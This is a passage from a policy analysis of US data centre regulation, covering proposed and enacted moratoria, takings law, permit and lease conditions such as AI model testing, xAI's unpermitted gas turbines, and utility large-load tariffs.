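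The export ban would take effect the day the bill became law. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit shipments of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws comparable to those on Congress's list. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban also addresses the objection that companies would send the chips they could not install in Michigan to a site overseas.

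The ban would begin before the United States had passed its own laws, though, so officials would have to compare foreign laws with American ones that did not yet exist. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, and close allies would lose access along with rivals. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so the ban would also work poorly unless the department applied it to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, as it already does with some of its chip controls.

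### New York's order

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, making New York the first state to pause data centre permits statewide. The order covers sites that can use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts those that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

The order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from deciding certain discretionary permits, which require officials to exercise judgement, but it does not halt all construction. Local governments can still issue zoning approvals and building permits. According to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), a project can go ahead if it needs only those local approvals, or if the department had declared its state application complete before 14 July. New York law sets deadlines for deciding complete applications, which may be why Hochul chose that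 cut-off.

Foley points out that the order has no fixed deadline, although Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year and many people call it a one-year moratorium. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final generic environmental impact statement and its findings, so a slow study would prolong the pause without a vote. "Generic" means that the study covers data centres as a class rather than a single project. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) lists the study's subjects as energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also hold a public hearing.

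The study's list does not cover what the data centres will be used for, and the 50-megawatt threshold makes little sense as a limit on AI. A 49-megawatt site could hold more than 23,000 of the chips used in the earlier conversion. In 90 days, those chips could train a model with about seven times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The order is easier to defend as a measure to protect the grid. It cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre requests waiting for a grid connection in New York in May 2026, more than a fifth of the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. Many of these data centres will never be built, and the order may not cover some of them. But over 8 gigawatts of requests were added in 2025 alone, so state officials had good reason to want time to decide who should pay for new lines.

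New York's legislature passed a stronger measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The act would stop state permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It would also add permanent rules on electricity rates, labour and public hearings. A member of Hochul's staff called the act complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks continued.

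Anna Kelles, an Assembly member who had first wanted a three-year pause, called the order the beginning of "an important process" and asked Hochul to sign the act as well (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). On 2 December the act had not yet reached the governor's desk, and supporters were rallying for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). A developer who has shrunk a project to 49 megawatts therefore can't be sure it will stay outside the rules.

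### Maine, Oregon and projects already under way

Before New York acted, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override.

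In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data centre at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. Jay had spent two years on the data centre project, which had a contract and several permits, and Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, so she thought the project would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

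The state chamber of commerce had also asked for a veto. Sachs, who chairs the legislature's energy committee, replied that protecting one project could have serious consequences for electricity customers, the grid and the environment across Maine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Mills still promised to set up a council to study data centres, and she signed a separate law barring them from state business tax incentives.

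An exemption for Jay would have cost the bill's supporters very little. The four measures treat such projects quite differently:

| | Status in early December 2026 | Size covered | When it ends | Projects under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | In committee | Any size for AI at scale, otherwise above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | When Congress passes the required laws and lifts the pause | Must stop |
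| New York's order | In force | 50 MW or more | When the state finishes its study | Continue if the state application was complete |
| New York's act | Passed, not signed | 20 MW or more | After one year | Continue if construction had begun |
| Maine's LD 307 | Vetoed | Above 20 MW | November 2027 | No exemption for Jay |

A complaint over one paper mill town was enough to stop a pause that the governor supported in principle, and the federal bill would face the same complaint from every town with a half-built site. Its sponsors have a reason for refusing exemptions. Projects under way will supply most of the new compute of the next few years, so a pause that exempted them would do little to slow AI in that time.

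In October, Oregon went further than its September order on state land. Governor Kotek told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving new air and water pollution permits for data centres until July 2027. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data* (2026) treats this as a moratorium in practice. The industry criticised the decision, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

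So did Umatilla, a small Oregon city with more than 20 data centre projects operating or under development. Five of its six councillors voted to declare a state of emergency over lost tax revenue and authorised the city manager to seek "administrative and judicial remedies". Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reported no known earlier case of a city threatening legal action over a statewide pause. City staff told the council that current reserves were healthy, so the emergency mostly concerned future income, including a bond for a police station. But like Jay, Umatilla wanted the data centres, and a statewide pause overrides such towns to help those opposed to them.

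### Local pauses

Most moratoria are local. On 25 March 2026, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with a moratorium and 12 states where legislators were pursuing a statewide one. The office was promoting its own bill at the time, and its count includes rural townships that no developer had approached. The number has probably risen since. In November, voters in eight states faced 41 ballot measures to ban or restrict data centres (Merino, 2026, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*).

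A local pause usually gives planners time to write zoning rules for a type of building their code does not cover. San Marcos, Texas, went further and made data centres ineligible under its zoning laws. Hallas (2026) reported in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* that it was the first city in the state to do so.

### Compensation, state law and federal override

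A government that pauses construction may have to compensate landowners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the main case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped most building around parts of Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that a ban on all use of their land, however short, automatically entitled them to payment. They relied on a 1992 case in which the Supreme Court had applied that rule to a permanent ban that left land without any value.

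The court rejected their argument by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that land keeps its future value during a temporary ban and regains its lost value when the ban ends. It said judges should therefore weigh, in each case, the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the nature of the government's action. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, counted almost six years of restrictions in total and worried that governments could avoid paying owners by calling a ban temporary.

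A developer would have a weak case against New York. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, and the owner of a paused site can still farm the land or build a warehouse on it. S. 4214 is riskier for the government because it has no end date and stops work in progress. Suppose one company has bought a field for $20 million and another has spent $3 billion on a half-finished data centre, both with money borrowed at 8%. A year's pause costs the first $1.6 million in interest and the second $240 million. The second could also argue much more convincingly that it relied on the rules in force when it started. It could still lose, because courts seldom order compensation when an owner keeps some valuable use of the property. If it won, the court would usually award it money, and the pause could continue.

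State law often limits local pauses more tightly. Cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them. California, for example, lets a city adopt an urgent zoning pause for 45 days by a four-fifths vote and extend it to two years at most. Many states also recognise vested rights, which protect developers who already have permits or have done enough work. A township that turned a pause into a permanent ban could face the kind of exclusionary zoning claim that Saline settled.

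A state can also overrule its cities by statute, as several have done to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) says legislators are unlikely to do the same for data centres, which are far less popular than homes.

The federal government has not overridden local bans so far. President Trump's executive orders speed up federal permits but leave state powers over land use, zoning and utilities in place, according to MultiState. In 2025 the House passed a bill with a clause blocking state and local AI laws for ten years, which was also called a moratorium. Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group that opposed the clause, thought it would also cover laws on data centres. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

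Congress could try again to override local objections to data centres. Experts cited by the law firm Bracewell (2026) see a precedent in gas pipelines and long-distance power lines, where federal authority can prevail over such objections. But data centres, unlike pipelines, have no federal statute or licensing agency, so an override would need a new law.

Some Republicans want to protect state and local control over where data centres are built. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (Office of Rep. Barrett, 2026) would forbid federal agencies to override state or local siting powers on land that the federal government doesn't own. It went to committee on 20 August as H.R. 10119 (FastDemocracy, *HR 10119*, 2026). A bill from Rep. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania would restrict developers' lawsuits against towns that reject them (Axios, *Congress wants in on the data center backlash*,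 2026), which would have helped Saline Township.

### The federal bill after the midterms

S. 4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). By the end of August, the House bill, H.R. 9442, had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and was waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

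The committee had little interest in a national moratorium over the summer. Its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, endorsed one on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill (Siegel 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). But a week later the committee was preparing to vote on data centre energy legislation that did not include one (Siegel and Portuondo 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair, said through a spokesperson that a pause risked "slowing innovation" in the competition with China. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* also quoted a doubtful Democrat, Kathy Castor: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Senator John Fetterman, another Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", according to an opinion piece in the Washington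 Examiner.

Then Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, where data centres were a major issue. On 17 November, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members held a press conference to demand passage of the moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. McGovern and Pallone would normally become chairs of their committees in January, which gives the bill a much better chance of a hearing than it had in July.

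A few days earlier, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri had urged Senate Republicans to act on AI before they lost their majority, and included a data centre moratorium among his proposals. In February he had backed a milder bill that would make data centres supply their own power. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) identified possible Republican allies in Roger Marshall of Kansas, who supports local moratoria, and Jon Husted of Ohio, who wants technology companies to pay for the power they need. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in the article, said that a coalition that wants accountability may not be willing to halt construction nationally.

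Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then have to reintroduce theirs. Even if the new bill passed both chambers, President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. A national moratorium before 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless Trump changes his position or many more Republicans follow Hawley.

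Politicians in some states have looked for more widely acceptable approaches. South Dakota's legislature rejected a moratorium and instead passed a law that makes large data centres cover their own costs and lets local governments block them. In Georgia, Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide pause with exemptions for individual projects. A developer could build without waiting for new legislation if its data centre did not raise water or electricity bills or pollute the air or water, and if it made no secret agreements with local officials.

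## Permit conditions: what a government can demand in return for permission to build

Warnock's plan for Georgia would have let a project go ahead during a pause if it met certain terms. Governments more often write such terms into ordinary permits, without a pause. They can use permits to set many of the rules for a data centre's noise, water, exhaust and roads. Their ability to influence how a company develops AI depends mostly on what they give in return. An agency that leases out its own land or grants a tax break can demand much more than one that only issues permits.

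### How a conditional permit works

When a developer applies for a permit, officials estimate how the project would affect its surroundings. If the zoning already allows data centres and the plans meet the written standards, officials usually have to approve the project and can add few conditions. For a rezoning or a special-use permit, the law lets them use their judgement to refuse the project, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a wall to block noise or fixed hours for testing the diesel generators.

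Permit conditions usually bind later owners of the site. If an operator breaks one, the agency can order it to comply, fine it or, in serious cases, revoke the permit. Enforcement works only if an inspector can check the condition. Anyone with a sound meter can check the 55-decibel limit at Saline, but checking whether a company has tested an AI model properly requires access to the model and people who know how to test it, and few counties have either.

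### Biden's order on federal land

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden made the clearest attempt to tie a building site to the conduct of AI development. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each on their own land. Companies would lease these sites for data centres that could train a model about as good as the best of its time. The main aim was speed, so the departments were to choose the winning companies by the end of June 2025, and the data centres were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

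Applicants had to describe the AI training they planned to do at the site. Nobody involved in the Saline approvals could have demanded this. The departments also had to write several duties concerning AI models into the leases, as far as their legal powers allowed. A company that owned or operated one of the data centres would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluated advanced models. The agreement would provide for joint research and evaluations of any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, to assess national security risks and other significant risks. The company would have to follow government standards for physical and computer security, including protection of model weights. It would also have to report its investors, exclude any that the departments considered a security risk, and offer its models to the government for national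 security work at market rates or better.

The remaining terms were closer to ordinary permit conditions. The company had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. It had to pay all the costs, including decommissioning the site, and plan to offer spare compute to small firms.

The testing duty was fairly weak. The order set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the institute no power to stop a training run or block a release after a bad result. It also left a gap by allowing one company to own the building while another trained the model. The duty to sign fell on the owner or operator, who would have needed a matching clause in its contract with the developer.

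Companies would probably have minded the testing requirement less than the requirement for hourly clean power, which would have been expensive and slow to arrange for a frontier data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Any company that found the terms too demanding could build on private land instead.

### What Trump's order left in place

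President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order with one sentence in Executive Order 14318, 190 days after Biden signed it. The Energy Department announced its first four sites the next day, so the testing clause was never included in a lease there, and it is unknown whether developers would have accepted it.

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the new order, covers AI projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Projects can qualify for help through their size, a commitment to spend $500 million, their value to national security, or designation by a cabinet secretary. None of these criteria requires a company to test or secure a model. The order offers federal land and financial support, and directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews.

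Ordinary environmental law still applies, including limits on air and water pollution and protections for endangered species. Leases on military bases must be competitive and take account of the base's security. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, points out that many of the promised changes require agencies to rewrite regulations, which is slow and likely to lead to lawsuits. The environmental conditions are therefore much harder to remove than the lease terms, which Trump could cancel with a signature.

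The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so a future energy secretary could probably put a testing clause into a lease without waiting for Congress. A clause in a signed lease would last longer than one in an executive order. If a company had signed such a lease in June 2025, the revocation would not by itself have changed its terms, although the government could have agreed to drop the clause or chosen not to enforce it.

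### The legal test on private land

Most data centres stand on private land, where the US Constitution limits what officials can demand in return for a permit. The limit is meant to stop agencies from using permits to obtain land or money they would otherwise have to pay for. Three Supreme Court cases set out the main rules.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission said the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, and would allow it only if the couple let the public walk across their strip of beach. The court ruled for the couple because a path along the beach would not help people on the road see the water. Under the ruling, a condition needs an "essential nexus", or real link, to the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

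*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of "rough proportionality" between what a government demands and the project's impact, based on an assessment of the particular project. A shop owner in Oregon wanted a bigger store and a paved car park, and the city demanded part of her land for flood control and a cycle path. The path was linked to the project because more customers would mean more traffic, but the city had said only that the path could offset some of that traffic, without showing that it would.

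El Dorado County, California, charged George Sheetz a $23,420 traffic fee, taken from a standard schedule, for permission to put a manufactured home on his land. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the test for permit conditions applies even to fees set by a legislature. It did not decide whether a standard fee for a whole class of projects must be tailored as closely as a demand made of a single project. That question would matter to a state that charged every data centre the same fee per megawatt.

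Suppose a county has to rebuild a road for $6 million, and a traffic study attributes 40% of the need to a new data centre. The county can ask the developer for $2.4 million. A demand for the full $6 million would probably be out of proportion to the data centre's impact, while a demand for $2.4 million to build a library would be unrelated to the traffic it causes.

Suppose the county asks for $2.4 million to pay for experts who would check whether any model trained at the site could help someone make a pathogen. The county could argue that this danger is one of the project's impacts because the building makes the training possible. A court would probably disagree, because the company could release the model from anywhere and the harm could occur anywhere, so the danger has little to do with how the land is used. The county would find it just as hard to show that the payment is proportionate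 to the project's impact. The developer could train the same model in another state, and there is no accepted way to work out how much of the risk comes from one building.

The county might do better if it asked for no money and only required the developer to test its own models. The three cases protect property, and a duty to run tests may not count as taking any. But the county would still need authority from its state, and zoning laws generally give it power only over land use. California's SB 53 goes further and bars new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A state legislature has much broader powers, but it can require tests directly, through a rule on AI models, without using a building permit.

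The legal test matters only if the developer objects. The company in the earlier example has $3 billion, borrowed at 8% interest, in a half-finished data centre. Each week of delay costs it about $4.6 million, so it might accept a $2.4 million demand that it could defeat in court. Local governments therefore have some bargaining power that the test doesn't account for, and companies may agree to terms on AI if they are cheap enough. However, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that an agency can't avoid the test by refusing a permit because the applicant turned down an unlawful demand.

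### Landlords, buyers and subsidies

Officials have more freedom to set conditions when a company wants something that belongs to the government. Landowners have a right to make reasonable use of their land, and the permit cases stop officials from demanding something in exchange for that right. But nobody has a right to a lease on an Energy Department site, a government contract or a tax break. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the offer and still build on its own land.

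Tax breaks are the most promising place for states to attach such conditions, because the breaks are large and many states already offer them. Under a 2024 law, Michigan exempts large data centres from its 6% sales and use tax if they invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs. On $10 billion of chips and other equipment, the exemption would be worth $600 million. If the legislature also required $2.4 million of model testing, the testing would cost 0.4% of what the exemption is worth, and the state would largely avoid the county's problem of linking the tests to the land.

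Competition between states is the main difficulty, because a developer can take its project to a state that offers a similar tax exemption with fewer conditions, although access to power may matter more to the developer than tax. Critics of the subsidies would rather states kept the money. Maine's ban on business tax incentives for data centres protects state revenue, but it also prevents the state from using those incentives to bargain over AI.

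A government can also set conditions as a customer. On the same day as his permitting order, Trump signed another that told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. These standards apply to the model itself, wherever the developer trained it, though their aim is not to prevent catastrophes.

Subsidies can also come with fewer conditions. The July 2025 order presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to trigger a federal environmental review. A $10 billion data centre could receive $4.9 billion in federal loans, and the presumption would be that the loans do not trigger a review.

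Courts limit the conditions a government can attach to benefits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must declare their opposition to prostitution. The government could decide what its own programme paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. That case was about speech, and a court might treat model testing differently. Still, a lease clause like Biden's, which covers models trained or run at the site, is legally safer than one covering every model the company makes. States also can't use their spending to impose rules that federal law reserves for the federal government. If Congress overrode state AI laws, that might also stop states from using tax breaks for the same purpose.

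### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A permit condition does little if the developer starts without the permit. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, ran gas turbines without air permits at two sites near the Tennessee-Mississippi border. The fullest account is the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed against the company in federal court, so it gives only one side.

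At its first site, in Memphis, the company had 16 turbines by August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025, when their capacity was 421 megawatts. After months of protest, the county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025. The permit limits the plant's emissions to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

The company then did much the same in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. On 29 July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality agreed that the turbines needed no permit, because they would stay on trailers and leave within a year. Three arrived on 1 August. The number grew quickly, according to the complaint and to later reports by Route Fifty in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*,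 and Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*:

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 |
| January 2026 | 27 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 |
| End of July 2026 | 69 |

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant like this needs a permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The applicant has to show by modelling that the air will stay within federal limits, and has to use the best pollution controls available. The public can comment on the application. The NAACP calculated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold.

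If regulators don't act, private citizens can sue. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026, waited the 60 days the act requires for some claims, and sued on 14 April. It alleged that the company had built and run the plant without state permits, avoided the federal review for major polluters, and broken the rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. It asked the judge to stop the turbines until they had permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

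The company replied that the turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt. A January 2026 rule from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made that harder to argue by stating that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary. In June, the US Justice Department nevertheless asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the EPA had chosen not to require this kind of permit and that private groups could not override that choice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* objects that the government seemed to blur the difference between declining to enforce a duty and deciding that no duty exists.

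The government also cited national security. The Defense Department told the court that the data centre was critical and that the military had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

In October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but denied its request to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress had meant people to be able to sue even when officials decline to enforce the act, according to Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 30 October she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). That decision removes xAI's main defence, but the judge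 has not yet made a final ruling on whether the company broke the law.

Meanwhile, the company had obtained a permit for a permanent plant of 41 other turbines on the same site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, one of the groups representing the NAACP, appealed. The state's permit board upheld its decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The state has been stricter about water. According to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026), the state alleges that a company subsidiary began building a data centre in Southaven without the necessary water permits, and the fines could reach $6.1 million. The company is cooperating.

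The dispute does not appear to have delayed the computing. The number of temporary turbines more than doubled in the months after the NAACP sued, and some were still running in October. The company agreed in July to remove all 69 by 2027, but the state had already exempted the turbines only on condition that they be removed within a year. When the permanent plant ran late, the state let some stay for another five months.

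The possible fines are small compared with the value of an early start. If the court found one violation lasting from 1 August 2025 to the ruling on 30 October 2026, the maximum penalty would be about $57 million. By the earlier conversion, the 495 megawatts from the first 27 turbines could run about 240,000 AI chips, so the penalty would be roughly $240 per chip, while each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Even if the court counted all three claims separately, a company racing its rivals might accept the fines in order to start early.

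A court order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious. The company said a sudden loss of power would largely stop Grok from working, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The NAACP requested such an order in May, but none had stopped the turbines by late October. Judges may hesitate to shut down a system that millions of people and the military already use, which gives a company another reason to start before it has a permit.

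The permit should still make a large difference to the neighbours. It limits the permanent plant to about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a quarter of what the first 27 temporary turbines could emit. But the permanent plant will have a capacity of 1,200 megawatts, about 2.4 times that of those turbines, so the company can run far more chips while complying fully.

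## Electricity rules: connection, price and cut-off

Most developers would rather buy electricity from the grid than build a power plant as xAI did. To do so, they need an agreement with a utility on terms that a regulator has approved. Those terms can keep a data centre waiting for years, make it pay for electricity it never uses, and let the utility cut its supply in an emergency. They don't depend on what the chips are used for, so a company that tests its models carefully gets no priority in the queue for a connection.

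### From application to power

In March 2023 AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio. It expected them to need about 30,000 megawatts, while its existing customers use 8,000 to 10,500 at peak. The pause lasted 28 months, more than twice as long as New York's is meant to last, and no legislature voted for it. It ended in July 2025, when the state's regulator approved new terms and told the utility to resume sign-ups (Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*, 2025).

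AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the steps for a new data centre of 25 megawatts or more. Other American utilities use broadly similar steps.

| Step | What happens at AEP Ohio | What a regulator can do at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer names a site it controls, its final load and how fast the load will grow | Reject requests that have no site |
| Study fee | The developer pays $10,000 to $100,000 within 45 days | Set the fee and drop anyone who pays late |
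| Grid study | Engineers work out which new lines and equipment the load needs | Delay service until the grid can carry the load |
| Contract | The developer has 60 days to sign, then posts collateral | Set the minimum payments, the contract length and the collateral |
| Upgrades | The utility builds; a developer that cancels repays the local building costs | Decide who pays for the rest |
| Energisation | The utility switches on the supply | Require equipment that can cut it off again |

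The grid study causes the longest delays. Engineers add the proposed data centres to a computer model of the network, remove one line or transformer at a time, and check whether its loss overloads other equipment. They then repeat the test with two failures in a row.

In November 2025 AEP Ohio (2025) told the developers of 36 sites, who wanted 13,023 megawatts in total, that it could not reliably serve any of the sites until a new high-voltage line from Indiana was finished, probably in late 2031. A third of the load would also need a regional upgrade that nobody had yet chosen, and the utility used 2033 as a planning date for those sites. A developer that had met every deadline would therefore wait at least six years.

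Regulators can seldom refuse a data centre outright, because utilities have a legal duty to serve the customers in their area. Officials can turn a developer away for missing a deadline, but not because they distrust its AI.

### Paying for unused power

If a utility builds lines for 100 megawatts and the data centre uses 60, other customers may have to cover part of the cost. Large-load tariffs, special price schedules for very big customers, are meant to prevent this by charging for a minimum amount even if the customer uses less. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) cites a count of at least 38 such tariffs in the United States since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026.

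Under a flat 85% minimum, the customer in this example pays for 85 megawatts, 25 more than it uses. AEP Ohio's formula is slightly gentler at that size. Above 75 megawatts, it charges for 57.5 megawatts plus everything over 75, up to a ceiling of 85% of the contract:

- 57.5 MW + (100 − 75) MW = 82.5 MW

The ceiling takes over at about 117 megawatts. The utility's previous minimum was 65%, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

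AEP Ohio owns no power plants, so these are charges for delivering electricity. If they come to $10 per kilowatt a month, the customer pays $2.7 million a year for the 22.5 megawatts it doesn't use. By the earlier conversion, a 100-megawatt site can hold about 48,000 chips, which would cost around $1.4 billion at $30,000 each. Paying for the unused power adds about 0.2% to that cost each year, which is very unlikely to stop an AI company that has a use for the chips.

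The length of the commitment is a bigger deterrent, at least for weaker companies. The contract runs for eight years after a build-up period of up to four years. A customer can leave early only after the fifth of those eight years, and must then pay three years of minimum charges, or $29.7 million in this example. It must also post collateral worth half the minimum charges for the whole term, which would be at least $39.6 million here, even without counting the build-up period. Companies with a strong credit rating and plenty of cash are exempt from the collateral requirement. Microsoft would easily qualify, but a start-up would have to post the collateral years before it received any electricity.

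AEP Ohio says the tariff has worked. Of the original 30,000 megawatts, developers paid for studies of about 13,000 and signed contracts for 5,642, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). In *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association replied that the 30,000 figure was always a speculative claim made to the press and that the utility had never used it for planning. The association added that the regulator's staff had found the company's load forecasts overstated, with some data centre demand counted more than once.

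The manufacturers have a good point about the starting figure. The later fall, from 13,000 to 5,642, is better evidence because those developers had paid a fee. But they received their contracts only weeks after learning they would get no power before late 2031, so some may have left because of the wait.

Growth in Ohio will also continue. Data centres had signed contracts for another 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect. This brings the total to nearly 18,000 megawatts, or 1.7 times the highest recent peak demand from all AEP Ohio's customers combined.

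The manufacturers have asked the Ohio Supreme Court to strike down the tariff, arguing that a utility should not single out one industry. The state's consumer advocate defended the tariff in a March 2026 brief, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

New Jersey put similar protections into law in July, when Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026) and its Senate companion, S731. Data centres will have to guarantee, for ten years, payment for at least 85% of the electricity they request. The state's utility board has a year to write the standards and can set the size threshold no higher than 50 megawatts. It must count connected or jointly owned buildings on one site as a single data centre, and must stop developers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a project or a company. Utilities then have 180 days to propose their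 tariffs, so the new prices may not apply before 2028.

The law also lets a data centre meet part of its capacity requirement by paying to reduce other people's electricity use. If 10,000 households each accept a device that cuts their air conditioning by two kilowatts on the hottest afternoons, the data centre that pays for the devices can count 20 megawatts towards the requirement. The New Jersey Governor's Office calls this the first mechanism of its kind.

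### The bill for power plants

A minimum payment covers the cost of the wires near a data centre but does little to limit what customers pay for power plants. PJM, the grid operator for New Jersey, Ohio and all or part of eleven other states, holds auctions that pay plants to be available when demand peaks. Customers across the region share the cost, so a new data centre in Ohio can raise bills in New Jersey.

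PJM's auction for the year from June 2025 cost a total of $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reran the auction without any data centres and got $5.4 billion, so it attributed the other $9.3 billion to them, about three quarters of the increase. By early 2026 it had done the same for the next two auctions, and it estimated that data centres accounted for $23.1 billion across all three, or 49% of the total cost.

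The consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) estimated a lower share in a report paid for by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. E3 attributed about half of the same price rise to growth in peak demand, mostly from data centres, and the rest to plant closures, changes in the auction rules and other limits on supply. Depp reports that E3 also found no evidence that other customers had systematically subsidised data centres in the past.

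The two estimates measure different things. The monitor removed every data centre from its calculation, including those that had been running for years, while E3 looked at growth. The result also depends on which cause the analyst removes. Suppose a region has 100 plants and needs 101, so the price jumps. The price would not have jumped if two plants' worth of data centres had never opened, or if two old plants had never closed, so an analyst could blame either cause for the whole increase.

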